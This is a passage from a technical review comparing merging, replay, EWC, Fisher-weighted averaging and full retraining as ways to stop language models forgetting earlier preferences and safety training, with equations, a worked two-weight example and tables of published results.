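But like DPO's reference model, the penalty applies only to the new prompts, whereas EWC estimates parameter importance on the data in $A$. Methods that match the old model's internal activations on new data, such as the version of Learning without Forgetting that Alssum and colleagues test, have the same limitation. Measuring the divergence on stored prompts from $A$ would remove it, but would also make the method a form of replay.

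### Merging

The simplest merge draws a straight line between the old and new weights and picks a point on it:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

The merge coefficient $\alpha$ is the newer model's share of the merge. The developer trains on $B$ in the normal way and merges afterwards, so they can try several values of $\alpha$ and test each result without retraining. They can also use a different coefficient for each group of layers, and Lin and colleagues propose a method for choosing these coefficients.

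A developer with many rounds can merge after each one and start the next round from the merged model. The value of $\alpha$ determines how quickly the influence of older rounds fades. Suppose each round ends at its own optimum regardless of where it started. With $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout, three rounds have shares of 25%, 25% and 50% of the merged model, and a fourth cuts the first round's share to 12.5%. Setting $\alpha = 1/t$ in round $t$ keeps the shares equal but gives each new round less influence.

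*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) combines parallel and sequential training. In each round, several copies of the model train on different slices of the new data, and their average becomes the starting point for the next round. Random differences between the copies partly cancel in the average, so the merged model changes less than each copy did but keeps more of what the copies learned in common.

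Merging can also happen during a round. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, pause training at regular intervals, average the current weights with $\theta_A$ and continue from the result. They show that each merge is the exact solution of a small optimization problem, which with $\alpha$ as the newer model's share is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \arg\min_{u}\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}\|u-\theta\|^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\|u-\theta_A\|^2\right\}.$$

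The second term is an L2 penalty. The method behaves like training with that penalty when merges are frequent, and it is ordinary interpolation when there is only one merge at the end. If training continues after a merge, the model can recover some of the performance it lost on the new data.

Task vectors offer another way to describe merging. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) defines a task vector as the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and builds a merged model by adding scaled vectors to the original:

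$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_t \lambda_t\,\tau_t$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task vectors and found that adding them can combine abilities and that subtracting one can remove a behaviour, such as toxic output. Subtraction might therefore help when a new policy replaces an old norm.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains why adding task vectors can work by relating them to gradients. If two models each take a single gradient step from $\theta_0$ on their own datasets, adding their changes gives exactly the same result as one step on the sum of the losses. After longer training, the models' gradients are computed at different parameters, so the match is no longer exact.

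In sequential training, adding task vectors measured from $\theta_0$ counts the first change twice, because the second vector already includes it. If training on $A$ raises a weight by 0.4 and training on $B$ then raises it by another 0.1, the two vectors have values of 0.4 and 0.5 for that weight. Adding them in full gives 0.9, although training raised the weight by only 0.5.

MagMax, the method of Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MagMax*, is designed for sequential training and avoids this double counting by choosing between the vectors. After each new dataset, it works as follows:

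1. Fine-tune the latest sequentially trained model on the new data.
2. Compute each stage's task vector relative to the original model.
3. For each weight, take the value from whichever vector has the largest absolute change.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling factor, 0.5 in their experiments, and add it to $\theta_0$.

The next run continues from the sequentially trained model, not the merged one. Marczak and colleagues chose the largest change because it seemed to carry most of what the model had learned. When they kept only the largest 20% of one image model's changes, it performed about as well as the full model, but it needed more than 60% when they chose the changes at random. They also found that sequential training makes two vectors less likely to change the same weight in opposite directions.

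Suppose training on $A$ raises a weight by 0.4 and training on $B$ then lowers it to 0.1 above its original value. MagMax chooses the larger change, 0.4, and adds 0.2 to the original weight after scaling. This restores part of the increase that training on $B$ had mostly reversed. If training on $B$ had instead lowered the weight to 0.5 below its original value, MagMax would choose −0.5 and discard the change from $A$. MagMax compares only the sizes of the changes, so it can't distinguish accidental forgetting from a deliberate correction.

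Fisher-weighted averaging does use an estimate of importance. Matena and Raffel calculate the diagonal Fisher for each model on its own training data and then average each weight separately:

$$\theta_i = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,F_{A,i}\,\theta_{A,i} + \alpha\,F_{B,i}\,\theta_{B,i}}{(1-\alpha)\,F_{A,i} + \alpha\,F_{B,i}}$$

If a weight matters a lot to $A$ and little to $B$, the merged value stays close to $\theta_{A,i}$. If the Fisher information is the same for both models, the formula reduces to plain interpolation, so plain interpolation treats each weight as equally important to both datasets. The formula becomes unstable when both Fisher values are near zero. In that case, Matena and Raffel copy the weight from one chosen model. This made little difference because such weights hardly affect the output.

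In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of weighted merge for sequential training. On three versions of a handwritten-digit task, plain averaging scored 93.2% and the Fisher-weighted version scored 98.0% when the merged models had equal shares. Tuning the shares raised plain averaging's score only to 95.0%.

### Full retraining

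Full retraining goes back to $\theta_0$ and minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on all the datasets so far:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t w_t\,L_t(\theta)$$

The developer collects every earlier dataset, removes or relabels pairs that conflict with a newer policy, adds the new pairs and shuffles the combined data. With DPO, the original model can serve as the reference for every pair, which avoids the choice of reference model that comes with replay.

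The developer still has to choose the weights $w_t$. Shuffling all the pairs together weights each dataset by its size, so 2,000 pairs about a new medical rule would make up only 2% of a run with 98,000 older pairs. The developer may need to repeat the new pairs or give them a larger weight.

Replay with the whole of $A$ in the buffer and $w = 1$ minimizes the same objective as full retraining with equal weights, but replay starts from $\theta_A$. The starting point can affect the result because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a neural network's loss has many minima.

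Continual-learning studies often use joint training on all the data as an upper bound, as Buzzega and colleagues do. This bound is reasonable when one model can satisfy every dataset. When norms conflict, as safety and helpfulness did in Plaut's experiments, the weights $w_t$ determine the balance between them.

### When do the methods reach the same answer?

A comparison is easiest when both losses are exactly quadratic, because the end point of each method then has a formula. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the optima of the two losses and $H_A$ and $H_B$ their curvatures:

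$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_A)^\top H_A(\theta-\theta_A), \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_B)^\top H_B(\theta-\theta_B)$$

Full retraining with equal weights minimizes $L_A + L_B$. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

$$\theta^* = (H_A+H_B)^{-1}(H_A\theta_A + H_B\theta_B).$$

EWC with exact curvature and $\lambda = 1$ reaches the same point, $\theta^*$, because its penalty is then identical to $L_A$. The shape of $L_B$ does not matter, since EWC approximates only the old loss and trains on the new data directly. Fisher-weighted averaging with exact curvature and equal shares also reaches $\theta^*$, but only if both losses are quadratic.

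For plain averaging, subtracting the midpoint from the full-retraining optimum gives the error:

$$\theta^* - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A+\theta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(H_A+H_B)^{-1}(H_A-H_B)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

This is zero for every pair of optima only if $H_A = H_B$. An unequal merge coefficient can correct a difference in overall scale. For example, if $H_A$ is three times $H_B$, giving the new model a share of one quarter recovers $\theta^*$. But no single coefficient works in general when the two norms depend mainly on different weights.

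Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derived a more general result that does not require quadratic losses. They consider models trained separately on each dataset with a mild L2 pull towards zero, and compare their weighted average with a jointly trained model $\theta_{A+B}$:

$$\theta_{A+B} - (\alpha_A\theta_A + \alpha_B\theta_B) = -\sum_{t\in\{A,B\}}\alpha_t\left[\nabla L_t(\theta_{A+B}) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\right]$$

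The error depends on how much each dataset's gradient changes between the model trained on it and the joint model. If the models are close together, or the losses are nearly flat between them, the gradients change little and averaging is accurate. The error can't be calculated in advance, because the formula contains the joint model that merging is meant to replace. Daheim and colleagues therefore estimate the change from the curvature. The resulting merge is similar to Fisher-weighted averaging but has an extra term for the model that all the others started from.

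### A worked example with two norms

Consider a model with just two weights. Norm A has its optimum at $(0,0)$ and curvatures of 9 and 1, so it depends mainly on the first weight. Norm B has its optimum at $(1,1)$ and curvatures of 1 and 9, so it depends mainly on the second:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(9\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2), \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left((\theta_1-1)^2 + 9(\theta_2-1)^2\right)$$

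The model learns A first and then B.

| Method | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in turn | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Plain averaging, equal shares | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Replay, weight 0.1 on A | (0.53, 0.99) | 1.74 | 0.11 |
| L2 penalty, $\lambda = 3$ | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| EWC, exact curvature, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fisher-weighted averaging, exact curvature | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
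| Full retraining | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Full retraining leaves the first weight near A's optimum and moves the second close to B's, so each weight is set mostly by the norm that depends on it. Plain averaging moves both weights halfway, which leaves each one far from that norm's optimum. Changing the merge coefficient does not solve this, because reducing the loss on A to 0.45 requires a share of 0.3 for the new model, which raises the loss on B to 2.45.

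A small replay weight preserves less of A than averaging does but gives a much lower total loss (1.85, compared with 2.5). It moves the model's first weight nearly halfway back, because A's loss is steep in that direction and B's is not, and leaves the second almost at B's optimum. Raising the replay weight to 1 gives the same result as full retraining.

The L2 penalty also does better than averaging, even though it uses no information about A except the old weights. The penalty acts during training, so it is balanced against B's loss, which is more sensitive to changes in the second weight than in the first. Its total loss is lowest at a strength of 3. Merging with $\theta_A$ after every step of plain gradient descent leads to the same point for a suitable merge coefficient, so in this example frequent merging beats a single merge at the end.

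The result of a KL penalty depends on how strongly each weight affects the outputs on B's prompts. If the penalty has the same curvatures as B's loss, 1 and 9, then at $\lambda = 1$ training ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same point as plain averaging. The penalty strongly restricts the second weight, which matters for B, but barely restricts the first, which matters for A.

A-GEM has trouble for a different reason. The model starts at A's exact optimum, where any movement raises A's loss, so if A-GEM followed its constraint perfectly, the model would stay at $(0,0)$ with a loss of 5 on B. The method needs directions in which the old loss is flat. This example has none, though large networks probably have many.

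### What the example leaves out

In the example, EWC and Fisher-weighted averaging use the exact curvature, which isn't available for real models. The weights also don't interact, so nothing is lost by keeping only the diagonal. Suppose the old loss depends on the sum of two weights, $L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves this loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 2. The diagonal penalty is 1 in both cases, so a diagonal estimate can block harmless changes and penalize harmful ones too little.

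LoRA multiplies two small matrices together, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the model unchanged, but a diagonal penalty on their entries would be large. When merging models, developers who want to interpolate the full weights must average the products of the matrices rather than the matrices themselves. For example, if the two factors are both 2 in one model and both 0 in another, their products are 4 and 0, which average to 2. Averaging the factors first gives $1 \times 1 = 1$.

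Researchers also disagree on how best to estimate importance. Wiest's analysis is evidence against using the empirical Fisher in EWC, but *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) found it worked better than the standard version for merging. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher with a running record of squared gradients that common optimizers already keep. Merging improved considerably, though the results could be worse when the models had not trained long enough. None of these tests used preference data, so a developer would have to compare the estimates on it directly.

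A quadratic penalty can also underestimate how much the loss rises, because real losses are not quadratic. If a preference pair's margin falls from 4 to −2 during later training, the model now ranks the two responses the wrong way round, and the pair's DPO loss rises by about 2.11. A quadratic penalty with the standard Fisher, calculated at the original margin, predicts a rise of only 0.32, and one with the empirical Fisher predicts 0.006. The DPO loss is nearly flat at large margins and becomes much steeper as the margin shrinks, which a measurement at the start can't capture. Increasing $\lambda$ would raise the penalty for every weight, including those that matter only to uncertain pairs. Replay recalculates the loss as training proceeds, so it responds when the pair's margin starts to shrink.

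The main risk in merging is that the loss rises between the two models. Lee and colleagues found a smooth, bowl-shaped loss between image models when each started from the previous one, but a high barrier when they started separately. Rearranging a network's internal units can greatly change its weights without changing its behaviour, so the average of two unrelated networks may not work at all. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a survey, reports that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model usually have a path of nearly constant loss between them. Sequential preference training meets this condition because each model starts from the last, but a long or aggressive run could still move the weights too far.

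Replay avoids these approximations but depends on what is in the buffer. The example assumes the stored pairs represent A perfectly. In practice, if 0.5% of the old pairs concern a particular norm, a random buffer of 100 pairs has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The model could then stop following that norm while its loss on the buffer stays low. Sampling a minimum number of pairs for each norm would help, but only for norms the developer has identified.

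The problem with replay is worse for general abilities, which come mostly from pre-training. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pre-training data as RLHF data, but that was still only about 0.01% of the full pre-training set.

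## Which method best protects a model's earlier abilities?

Much of merging's reputation comes from an experiment on general abilities, not earlier preferences. Lin and colleagues wanted to reduce the "alignment tax", the general ability a model loses when it learns human preferences through RLHF. Their main tests, from 2023 and 2024, used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model they chose partly because its pre-training data is public, which made replay possible.

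### Averaging and the alignment tax

Lin and colleagues first trained the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then on HH-RLHF with a simple form of RLHF called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model writes 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best response to each prompt, and the model is trained on those responses. The next round starts from the resulting model.

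The tests covered three groups of abilities: answering common-sense and exam questions, reading comprehension, and translation from French to English. As the reward rose, reading and translation got steadily worse. Question answering improved at first and then declined.

The study compared averaging with early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties, LoRA, distillation (a penalty on differences between the old and new models' outputs) and a moving average of the weights during training. It ran each method at several settings and plotted reward against ability. All of the methods reduced the loss of earlier abilities but also gave up some reward. Averaging the models from before and after RLHF had a better Pareto front than nearly all the others. It also beat KL penalties of three strengths in a separate test with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm. The study did not test EWC.

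Lin and colleagues recommend a merge coefficient of 0.2, which they report reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. Their formula gives the RLHF-trained model only 20% of the weight at that setting, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that averaging lowers reward. A developer who wants to copy the setting should test the merge with the RLHF-trained model at 20% of the weight and at 80%.

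Averaging some layers helped more than averaging others. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest third of the layers and kept the RLHF-trained weights in the rest, both the reward and the general abilities improved. They suggest that the lower layers hold features that both kinds of task need, such as representations of words. They support this with a simplified mathematical model of two classifiers, in which averaging helps when the tasks are similar but the classifiers rely on different features, because different features rarely fail together. Averaging makes no difference when the tasks are unrelated. The model doesn't cover tasks that require opposite answers to the same prompt, which is the hard case for preferences.

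Heterogeneous model averaging, an improved version of plain averaging, gives each third of the network its own averaging coefficient. It fixes the mean of the three coefficients, so that the overall weight on the old model stays about the same, and then searches for the combination that best preserves the reward. The search uses about 2,000 high-reward responses from the RLHF-trained model and no data on the abilities the developer wants to protect. The method improved on plain averaging with all three RLHF algorithms tested, including DPO. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because of overfitting.

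They also applied averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small and measured against the unmerged model, so they don't show that averaging beats replay or a penalty after DPO.

### How much old data does replay need?

Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing pre-training text into the RLHF stage, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on question answering and translation.

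They attribute this to the replayed sample's limited coverage of the pre-training set, which had 1.2 trillion tokens. The sample may have contained too little material for some abilities. They put it at 0.01% of the set in one place and 0.03% in another. Both figures seem too low, because the sample was four times the 400 million tokens of RLHF data, which is 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the set.

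However, a small share of the pre-training text isn't necessarily a small sample. With 1.6 billion random tokens, a topic that makes up one millionth of that text would contribute about 1,600 tokens. The kind of text replayed may have mattered more than the amount. Lin and colleagues measured the tax relative to the model already trained on ShareGPT, but they replayed only text from the earlier pre-training stage. Replay therefore left out the conversations that had taught the model to respond to questions, whereas averaging pulled the weights back towards a model that had learned from them.

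Neither explanation applies well to an earlier preference dataset. If that dataset has 20,000 pairs, a buffer of 2,000 holds 10% of it, about 75 times the share in Lin and colleagues' largest test. The stored pairs also have the same form as the pairs the developer will test the model on. Replay should therefore protect earlier preferences better than it protected pre-trained abilities here, although a small buffer can still miss rare norms.

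Even for general abilities, a little replay can be enough. In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (2025), Hsiao, Lu and colleagues taught an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to transcribe speech, then to produce it, and finally to answer spoken questions. At each stage, the replay version added a sample from every earlier dataset, each equal to only 0.5% of the new dataset's size. The researchers did not have the model's original training data, so they used written questions and answers that a related Llama model had generated.

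The study compared replay with three kinds of merging. One was a plain weighted average of the models from all stages. The other two, TIES and DARE, discard some weight changes before combining the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on one of the study's three question sets and on an instruction-following test.

| Method | Written questions | Written instructions | Spoken questions, written answers |
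|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | 67.1 | – |
| No remedy | 14.3 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Weighted average | 19.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| TIES | 12.7 | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| DARE | 4.0 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 47.5 | 50.3 |

Replay prevented 93% of the loss on written questions and 66% of the loss in instruction following. The merges prevented almost none of this loss, but Hsiao and colleagues gave the newest model 90% of the weight in every merge and reported no other ratio, so merging was unlikely to recover old abilities. Replay also had an advantage on the new task, because the spoken questions came from the same collection as the replayed written ones.

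Replaying a small sample of generated text preserved most of the model's question answering, which makes Lin and colleagues' coverage explanation less convincing. But a model that has almost stopped answering written questions may need only a few examples to answer them again, while a gradual decline in translation may require more varied examples.

### One merge or many?

Lin and colleagues merged only after training had finished, as did Hsiao and colleagues. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) compared a single merge with repeated merging during training, and both with replay, in *Soup to Go*. They trained three language models on maths problems and then on legal tasks. During the legal training, they averaged the current weights equally with the maths model's weights, either once at the end or after each quarter of the run. For replay, maths examples made up 10% of the training mix.

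Each cell below gives accuracy in percent on a maths test (GSM8K), followed by accuracy on a legal test (CaseHOLD).

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths training only | 38 / 19 | 60 / 26 | 42 / 21 |
| Then law, no remedy | 0 / 76 | 0 / 78 | 0 / 64 |
| One merge at the end | 5 / 74 | 1 / 81 | 0 / 61 |
| Four merges | 31 / 67 | 35 / 79 | 46 / 53 |
| Replay, 10% | 33 / 72 | 51 / 79 | 49 / 46 |
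| Joint training on both | 40 / 76 | 59 / 83 | 54 / 86 |

A single equal merge preserved almost no maths ability, while four merges preserved most of it in two of the three models. Changing the merge coefficient didn't make a single merge as effective as four. When Kleiman and colleagues gave the maths model 75% of the weight in a single merge, Pythia scored 27% on maths and 42% on law, both lower than with four equal merges.

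Kleiman and colleagues describe repeated merging as comparable to replay. This is fair for Llama, where merging kept slightly less maths than replay but learned more law. But replay did somewhat better on both tests for Pythia, and for Qwen it gave a maths score 16 points higher with the same legal score. Even with only a 5% share of maths examples, replay left Qwen at 41% on maths, compared with 35% for merging.

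The result changed when Pythia learned programming after maths. One merge was now enough to keep maths at 33%, with 6% on a coding test, compared with 13% for plain sequential training. Replay kept maths at 32% but left the model unable to solve any coding problems. Kleiman and colleagues suspect poor training settings caused this failure. A method can therefore fail on one pair of tasks and work well on another, even with the same model.

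Without a remedy, Pythia's weights had moved a distance of 91 from the maths model by the end of the legal training. One merge halved that distance to 45.5, and four merges reduced it to 24. With replay the distance was 82, yet the model still scored 33% on maths, compared with 5% after the single merge. Keeping the weights close to their old values is one way to preserve an ability, but replay can preserve it even when the weights move a long way.

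Repeated merging also worked well over longer sequences of 20 image-classification tasks, where the best version did about as well as replay with a 5% or 10% share of old data. Joint training did much better than every sequential method, scoring 84% and 80% on the two image datasets. *AIMMerging* (2025), which also merges several times during training, reports better results than either replay or EWC on a sequence of language tasks with T5-large, an older and smaller model.

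### Merging compared with EWC

Kleiman and colleagues compared merging with EWC only on a small network that learned to recognize even digits and then odd ones. With the best settings for each method, repeated merging did better than an L2 penalty, which did better than EWC. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found EWC better than L2 on their own image tasks, so which penalty works better varies even in small experiments.

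*RECALL* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison using Llama-2-7B-chat. Its method needs no old data. After each task, it merges the newly trained model with the older ones, using separate coefficients for each layer. To set them, it runs a few representative examples from the new dataset through every model and compares the internal activations. An older model gets more weight at layers where its activations are close to the new model's. This tends to blend the lower layers more evenly, because models trained on different tasks differ mostly in their upper layers.

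The model learned five tasks in the order shown. Each cell gives the model's score on a task just after learning it, then its score on that task after learning all five.

| Task | No remedy | EWC | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.8 → 14.8 | 95.8 → 67.4 | 94.5 → 80.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 87.4 → 68.1 | 88.3 → 64.8 | 86.3 → 62.4 |
| Medical questions | 42.6 → 39.8 | 42.5 → 39.7 | 40.7 → 36.2 |
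| Translation | 45.3 → 34.9 | 47.9 → 33.5 | 45.7 → 43.1 |
| School reading exams | 86.2 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Final average | 48.7 | 58.6 | 62.3 |

RECALL has the highest final average and the best backward transfer, −11.2, compared with −17.3 for EWC and −28.4 for no remedy. But the sentiment task accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the final averages are 57.7 for RECALL, 56.3 for EWC and 57.2 for no remedy. RECALL still did much better on translation, but worse than both alternatives on reading comprehension and medical questions. EWC helped only on sentiment and, by a point, on the last task.

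Guessing on the sentiment task would score about 50%, because the model has to label each sentence "positive" or "negative". A score of 14.8% suggests that the model often stopped giving either label, perhaps because the school exams had just taught it to reply with a letter. It may still have been able to judge sentiment. If so, EWC and RECALL mainly preserved an answer format, which is useful but is little evidence of how well they preserve knowledge or judgement.

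Wang and colleagues used one task order and did not include replay or plain averaging in this sequence. In a separate test, the original model scored 88% on sentiment and a version trained on medical questions scored 9.9%. Averaging the two models' weights produced a model that scored surprisingly low, at 0.1%, while RECALL's merge of the same models scored 70.3%. Averaging a fine-tuned model with the model it started from is therefore not always safe, even though models with a shared origin usually have a path of low loss between them.

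### When plain sequential training forgets little

All of these experiments started from a substantial loss of earlier abilities. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no loss in models that control robots. These models take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. Hu and colleagues used GRPO and LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of simulated tasks, such as picking up and placing objects, one task after another within each set.

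The table shows results averaged over the three sets. The last column covers tasks that were not part of this training, so it is the closest measure of the model's earlier abilities. Positive numbers in the forgetting column mean a loss.

| Method | Success on trained tasks (%) | Forgetting (points) | Success on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.2 | – | 51.5 |
| Plain sequential training | 88.1 | −0.4 | 56.4 |
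| EWC | 78.4 | 0.5 | 54.8 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 85.9 | 1.6 | 53.0 |
| Dark experience replay | 83.4 | 2.1 | 54.9 |
| Merging | 76.3 | 1.8 | 54.4 |
| Joint training | 90.7 | – | 54.7 |

Plain sequential training came closest to joint training on the trained tasks and did best on the other tasks. EWC and merging did worst on the trained tasks because they held back new learning when there was almost no forgetting to prevent. Hu and colleagues tuned each remedy around the settings in its original paper. Weaker settings would probably have narrowed the gap, since EWC with no penalty and merging with all the weight on the new model are both equivalent to plain sequential training.

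To find out why the model forgot so little, they changed one part of the recipe at a time on one of the task sets. Forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 78.7 when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, to 40.9 without LoRA, and to 11.4 with a much smaller network. They also used Fisher information to measure how far the gradients on new tasks pointed in directions that mattered to pre-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the large model scored 0.02 and the small one 0.16. This could explain why EWC helped the large model so little, because new learning already mostly avoided the weights that EWC protects.

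Hu and colleagues made these changes only with plain sequential training, so the experiment doesn't show which remedy would have worked best once forgetting appeared. Its results are also a poor guide to DPO, since Bhandari and colleagues used LoRA on a model of similar size and still found losses of up to 10.7 points on earlier preferences.

### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments merged models differently. In the test with Pythia, maths and law, one merge kept 5% on maths and four merges kept 31%, a much larger gap than the one between four merges and replay. Hsiao and colleagues' merges were weaker still, with 90% of the weight on the newest model, so their result is poor evidence against merging in general, though it is good evidence for replay.

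The replayed data varied just as much. Kleiman and colleagues replayed examples of the task they later tested, and Hsiao and colleagues replayed questions similar to those in their tests. Lin and colleagues replayed general text and hoped it would preserve reading, reasoning and translation. Replay did well in most of the first two groups of tests and had mixed results in the third. This suggests that replay is the better choice when a developer has examples of the behaviour to be kept, and that averaging is more useful for abilities that no available dataset represents well. The case for EWC is weaker. It reduced forgetting in RECALL's sequence, but almost entirely on one task. On the robot tasks it did slightly better than merging, but both did worse than plain sequential training.

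None of these experiments measured whether a model kept the preferences it had learned from an earlier dataset. Lin and colleagues trained on human preferences, but only in one round, and they tested other abilities. The other experiments used no preference pairs. Their tasks also rarely conflict the way helpfulness and harmlessness do, because a model can learn law without changing its answers to maths problems.

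The tests also differ in whether the model has to write an answer. A model that replies in the wrong format can score close to zero on a benchmark, which may explain some of the largest losses above. In a test on preference pairs, the model writes nothing, so the test could miss that failure entirely.

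## Which method best preserves earlier preferences and safety training?

Replay has the best record on both earlier preferences and safety training. However, no study seems to have compared merging, replay, EWC and full retraining on the same sequence of preference datasets. In one of the two closest comparisons, Li and colleagues tested replay, EWC and full retraining on six preference datasets, but not a plain merge. In the other, Alssum and colleagues tested replay, EWC and merging, but they measured only safety behaviour, and the later training used maths problems, film reviews or code instead of preferences.

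### Six preference datasets in turn

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on each dataset, first with supervised training on good responses and then with DPO. After each dataset, they had the model respond to test prompts and scored the responses in three ways. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer. The third score is a quality grade from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which was also given the reference answer.

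The replay version kept up to 3,000 old examples, which made up 20% of the training data for each new dataset. The table gives the average of the three scores, followed by the judge's score alone.

| Method | Backward transfer, all scores | Final average, all scores | Backward transfer, judge only | Final average, judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −13.36 | 22.34 | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 | −11.82 | 46.15 |
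| GEM | −11.90 | 25.93 | −10.47 | 45.15 |
| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 | +1.31 | 57.42 |
| Full retraining | – | 38.00 | – | 57.01 |

Replay closed 63% of the gap in final average score between training with no remedy and full retraining, while EWC closed 24%. GEM did no better than EWC, even though it stores old examples, which it uses only to block harmful updates.

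Li and colleagues' method, LifeAlign, builds on replay. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $(1-\sigma(m))^2$, where $m$ is the reward margin, so pairs the model already orders confidently have little influence. After each stage, it discards the smallest components of the weight change, then halves the part that lies in the same directions as earlier stages' changes. This last step resembles merging because it adjusts the weights after training, but it does not test averaging an old model with a new one.

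The amount of forgetting also depended on the starting model. With replay, average backward transfer was −4.5 for Qwen, −2.4 for Mistral-7B and −0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues did not test EWC or full retraining on Mistral or Llama. Reversing the dataset order for Qwen reduced the drop in the judge's score under replay from 6.66 points to 3.41.

Some of the forgetting probably came from the supervised step, which used a learning rate 20 times that of DPO. Thede and colleagues found that supervised instruction tuning damaged general abilities more than DPO did, even at equal learning rates. A developer who uses only DPO may therefore see less forgetting, and smaller differences between the remedies, than Li and colleagues did.

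### What the average hides

Two of the three scores measure overlap in wording, which is a weak guide to whether a model still follows a preference. For example, "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I won't assist" express the same refusal in different words. On the harmlessness dataset, full retraining had a BLEU score of 5.3, against 17.6 for EWC and 13.0 for replay, but the judge scored it slightly higher than replay.

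The judge's scores on individual datasets give a less one-sided picture. The datasets below are in training order.

| Dataset | No remedy | EWC | Replay | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (following instructions) | 34.7 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| HC3 (matching human-written answers) | 37.7 | 22.8 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 50.2 | 61.8 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 34.6 | 47.7 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
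| Safe-RLHF (safety) | 43.1 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions) | 66.9 | 55.1 | 64.9 | 68.6 |

EWC outperformed replay on both HH-RLHF datasets, by 14 points on harmlessness and 16 on helpfulness. Replay's overall lead comes mostly from HC3, where EWC lost far more than plain sequential training did. Without HC3, the average would be 50.8 for EWC and 48.3 for replay. EWC also had higher BLEU scores on the HH-RLHF datasets, but replay had higher ROUGE scores.

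On the judge's score, EWC had worse backward transfer than plain sequential training but higher final scores. The reported figures imply that EWC's model averaged about 56 on the first five datasets just after learning each one, compared with about 49 for plain sequential training, so it could lose more and still finish ahead. The tradeoff was on the last dataset, TruthfulQA, where EWC scored 12 points lower than plain sequential training.

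Two of the published averages also don't match the individual scores. The judge's six scores for no remedy average 44.5, not the 39.7 in the main table, and the six BLEU scores for full retraining average 29.0, not 30.6. With averages recalculated from the individual scores, replay closes 61% of the gap to full retraining and EWC only 16%. Replay stays ahead of EWC, but LifeAlign moves slightly ahead of full retraining, at 37.7 against 37.5.

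Replay remains the safer choice on this evidence because it avoided a collapse like the one EWC had on HC3. The evidence for preferring it to EWC is much weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, which most of the other experiments study. Li and colleagues tested EWC at only one penalty strength, and a different strength might have changed the result on any of the six datasets.

### Safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning

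Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data face a similar problem, because harmless customer data can weaken the model's safety training. Alssum and colleagues tested this with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no chat or safety training. They first trained it on 10,000 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half useful answers to harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then trained it on one of three ordinary tasks: solving school maths problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing Python code.

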